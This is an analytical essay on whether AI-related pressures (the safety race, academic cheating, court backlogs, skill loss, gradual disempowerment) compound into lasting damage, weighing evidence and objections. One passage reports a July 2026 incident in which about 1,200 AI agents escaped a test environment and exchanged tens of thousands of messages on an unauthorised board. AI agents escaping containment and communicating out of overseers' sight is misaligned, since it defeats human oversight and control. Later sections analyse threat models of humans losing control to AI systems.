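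Pressures can reinforce each other without running out of control. Suppose a university has 100 extra cases of cheating, and the resulting backlog of hearings leads another 50 students to cheat. If those 50 cases lead to 25 more, and so on, the total levels off near 200. Cheating keeps growing only if each case leads to at least one more on average. Whether pressures run out of control therefore depends on how strongly each one worsens the next, and nobody has measured this all the way around any of the loops that critics propose.

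### Racing, incidents and trust

Competition might weaken safeguards, weak safeguards might cause incidents, and incidents might destroy the trust that companies need to slow down together. The effect of competition on safeguards has the best support, mostly from models. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita in which each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms join the race. Players in laboratory experiments also took more risks after a rival had done so. Changes in companies' safety policies suggest the same effect, but companies had other reasons to make them.

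Safeguards have also failed in practice. About 1,200 AI agents took part in the July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, and hundreds of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Nobody has shown that competition caused the failure, and a company with no rivals could have made the same mistake.

How incidents affect trust is mostly conjecture, partly because "trust" can mean the public's trust in AI companies or the companies' trust in each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms race to disaster when they trust each other too little, but the model does not include incidents that change this trust. Public distrust of the companies might even help, by leading people to demand rules.

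### Cheating, caseloads and enforcement

Weaker norms could give institutions more work, overworked institutions could enforce rules less well, and poor enforcement could weaken norms further. British universities, for example, have had to handle more proven cases of AI cheating. But AI can also add to the workload without making anyone less honest. Submissions to STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, roughly doubled because papers became easier to write.

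There is less evidence that overload weakens enforcement. Markers at Reading missed nearly all the machine-written exam answers in a field test, but they might have missed them even with half the workload. The claim that poor enforcement weakens norms is based on threshold models and on the finding that people lie more in countries where rule-breaking is common. That finding combines an experiment with a correlation. This evidence comes from different people in different places, and no researcher has followed one institution through the whole cycle.

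### Can weakened institutions still slow the race?

The two loops would connect if AI weakened the institutions that could restrain its developers or compensate people it harmed. This is conjecture, and it often lumps together very different institutions. AI-written essays may overwhelm universities, but universities don't regulate companies like OpenAI, and the US Congress was slow to regulate technology long before ChatGPT. Courts are a more plausible connection, since a backlog would delay lawsuits over harm from AI. Plaintiffs may already struggle to establish who is responsible, which Veilleux-Lepage calls the accountability gap.

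Institutions can also obstruct a slowdown when they work as intended. Antitrust law stops competitors from agreeing to limit competition, and Felstead (2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*) warned that it might prevent a joint pause. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks existing exemptions give only partial protection. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The subscribers accept that AI should slow for safety but object to companies arranging it among themselves. The lawsuit is an obstacle to coordination, but it arises from an 1890 law rather than from any damage AI has done to the courts.

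### Responses that limit the damage

Harm can also provoke a response that reduces it. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and stopped work on its next model, Astra. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The incident was not the only cause. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) also mentions the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI threatened humanity.

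These responses are real-world evidence that incidents can restrain companies, at least for a while. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the White House accord that followed the September statements did not limit the pace of AI development. Governments have also responded inconsistently. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. Five months later Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

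Public backlash has stopped individual data centres, but it has not stopped students from using chatbots. New norms could do more to curb that use, and experiments show that small groups can adopt new conventions quickly. So far, institutions have mostly added enforcement, as Princeton did with supervised exams.

All of these responses take time. Effective boiler laws, for example, were slow to arrive. A late rule can prevent future explosions, but it cannot restore skills or habits that people have already lost.

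### Gradual disempowerment

Lasting damage could happen without riots or incidents. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people's work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

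In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms make what ordinary people want because ordinary people earn money. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages, and firms would have less reason to serve them.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government reliant on AI with a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. The comparison is imperfect because Norway has great oil wealth and remains a democracy, though it was one long before it found oil.

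Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one that did people great harm.

Competition would drive the change in all three areas. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps human officials may fall behind a rival. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make human workers easier to replace.

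Government support, intended as a remedy for lost wages, could leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. All this might happen while the economy boomed, and automated police might stop protests before they began. Such a society could be quiet but unstable, because people would have lost the means to settle conflicts through rules they accept.

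Kulveit and colleagues support this with historical examples and reasoning about incentives, not with data showing that the process has begun. They also write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

### Competition, values and skills

Dafoe calls a broader version of this problem value erosion. Competition can push a company to give up any value that puts it at a disadvantage, not only safety. Dafoe suggests that global competition may already have eroded privacy and relative equality. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that values can erode even if nobody abandons their principles, because reckless countries may outgrow careful ones.

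MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss competition without coercion. A patient might choose an AI adviser because it gives better answers, and an office might hand its decisions to AI for the same reason. Each choice could be sensible, but together they could cause people to lose control over their institutions and parts of life that they value.

Rohde (2026) makes a related argument about skills in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*. In Rohde's account, AI produces work that looks finished, so managers conclude that it has replaced the ability behind the work. They hire fewer people and rely more on AI suppliers. Experienced staff spend time checking the output, their unwritten knowledge is lost when they leave, and few juniors learn to replace them. Rohde calls the result capability debt, by analogy with software shortcuts that someone must fix later. This offers a financial explanation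 for the fading expertise that worries Hartzog and Silbey, since the savings appear in the accounts immediately and the losses do not.

Rohde combines existing research and has no new data. One important source is a 2025 trial by METR, in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI on their own projects but believed that it had made them faster. The trial is good evidence that people misjudge AI's usefulness, but weak evidence about today's much better tools. The fall in young people's employment and the Polish colonoscopy study support the argument better, although neither shows an organisation losing an ability it could not rebuild.

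Losing a skill does lasting harm only if people still need it. Few drivers can shoe a horse, but they don't need to. If doctors can no longer find growths without AI, that is a problem when the system fails, or when nobody else can tell that it is wrong.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disaster include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that slows the process. They show society meeting no serious opposition as it slides towards disaster, although people have often organised against disruptive technology. Expectations alone can make people act. Customers who believe a bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, a forecast that AI will take control could create a movement strong enough to prevent it. Jedlička calls this kind of change a social singularity.

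Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union's protections for workers may soften job losses, and China's government can control both deployment and public debate. Kulveit and colleagues consider such differences but fear that countries that limit AI would lose power to those that don't. They also argue that AI could make protest less effective. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people would resist while they still had the power to succeed. The ballots and attacks of 2026 suggest that some would resist early. But Jedlička's alternative also includes violent conflict, between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people whom it has displaced.

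Another objection is that some people would keep their power. Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, argues that people who own capital would still have an income without wages, and that governments could tax AI's earnings. The few people who run the leading states and companies would also have strong reasons to coordinate before they lost control. Davidson guesses that if AI systems did what their owners wanted, the disempowerment of all humans would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Because the change would be gradual, people could also respond as problems appeared.

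Kulveit answers objections like these in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. Critics expect the state to help when people lose economic power, and culture or democracy to help when the state stops responding to them. Each expectation is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture would all depend less on people at the same time. A tax on AI, for instance, helps ordinary people only if the government still answers to them.

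Davidson's argument is convincing for the few people at the top. Formal power can become empty, as it did for British kings, but the kings lost their real power through civil war and revolution, and they knew it was happening. The argument is much less reassuring for everyone else, because Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence to a small elite through ordinary competition, without anyone plotting to take it from them.

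### The record of earlier shocks

Societies have adapted to steam, electricity and computers, and competition has helped them do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse call it "a major force for human progress", because it lowers costs and favours useful ideas. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's effects will take decades, societies may have time to adapt again.

Recovery can still be slow. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Wages later caught up, but many workers who lived through those decades never benefited.

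The historical record may also be a poor guide to AI. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people with others, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to compete with people at nearly all mental work. Competition among firms served people partly because people were the workers and customers. Jedlička, who relies on history himself, warns of survivorship bias, which here means judging a danger only by those who survived it.

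### Could slowing down concentrate power?

An agreement to slow the AI race could protect the companies already in front. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models. He estimates that the institute's model is six months behind the leaders and says that a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, makes a similar objection to a slowdown that companies arrange privately. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

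Several of these critics compete with the leading companies, so they have an interest in the outcome too. Bellamy's objection is strongest against a freeze that holds every company where it is. A ceiling on the most capable models would let smaller companies catch up while the leaders waited. That could be dangerous too, because in Bueno de Mesquita's model a race with more competitors is riskier. Government involvement, which Amodei wants, would make an agreement more accountable than a private one, though the leading companies could still lobby for terms that suited them.

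An agreement between states carries the same risk on a larger scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that major powers might create a global government to end their race. With no rival states, and with AI to enforce its rules, that government could last for an extremely long time even if people came to regret it.

### Telling temporary strain from lasting change

A strain is temporary if it eases once people remove its cause, whereas a lasting change remains, often because people have built other things around it. Jedlička gives the example of British railways, where Parliament chose a standard track width in 1846. Trains still use it because changing it would mean replacing track and trains together.

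Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking wages as a share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. They acknowledge that researchers do not yet know the thresholds for serious harm. The tests in the table check for recovery instead.

| Where to look | Sign of temporary strain | Sign of lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | After supervised exams begin, students think fewer classmates cheat | Students still think most classmates cheat years later |
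| Courts | Extra judges clear the backlog | People stop taking disputes to court |
| Skills | Staff regain their accuracy after practising without AI | Nobody remains who can teach them |
| Wages | Their share of national income recovers as people find new work | Their share keeps falling through booms and recessions |
| Government | Voters can get an AI system withdrawn | No elected government can run services without it |

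Some of these signs would take decades to read and can have other causes. Wages' share of income can fall because of trade or weaker unions, for example. Organisations can test skills much sooner. If a hospital has its doctors work without AI one day a month, it will find out whether they still have the skills to do so while it employs people who could retrain them.
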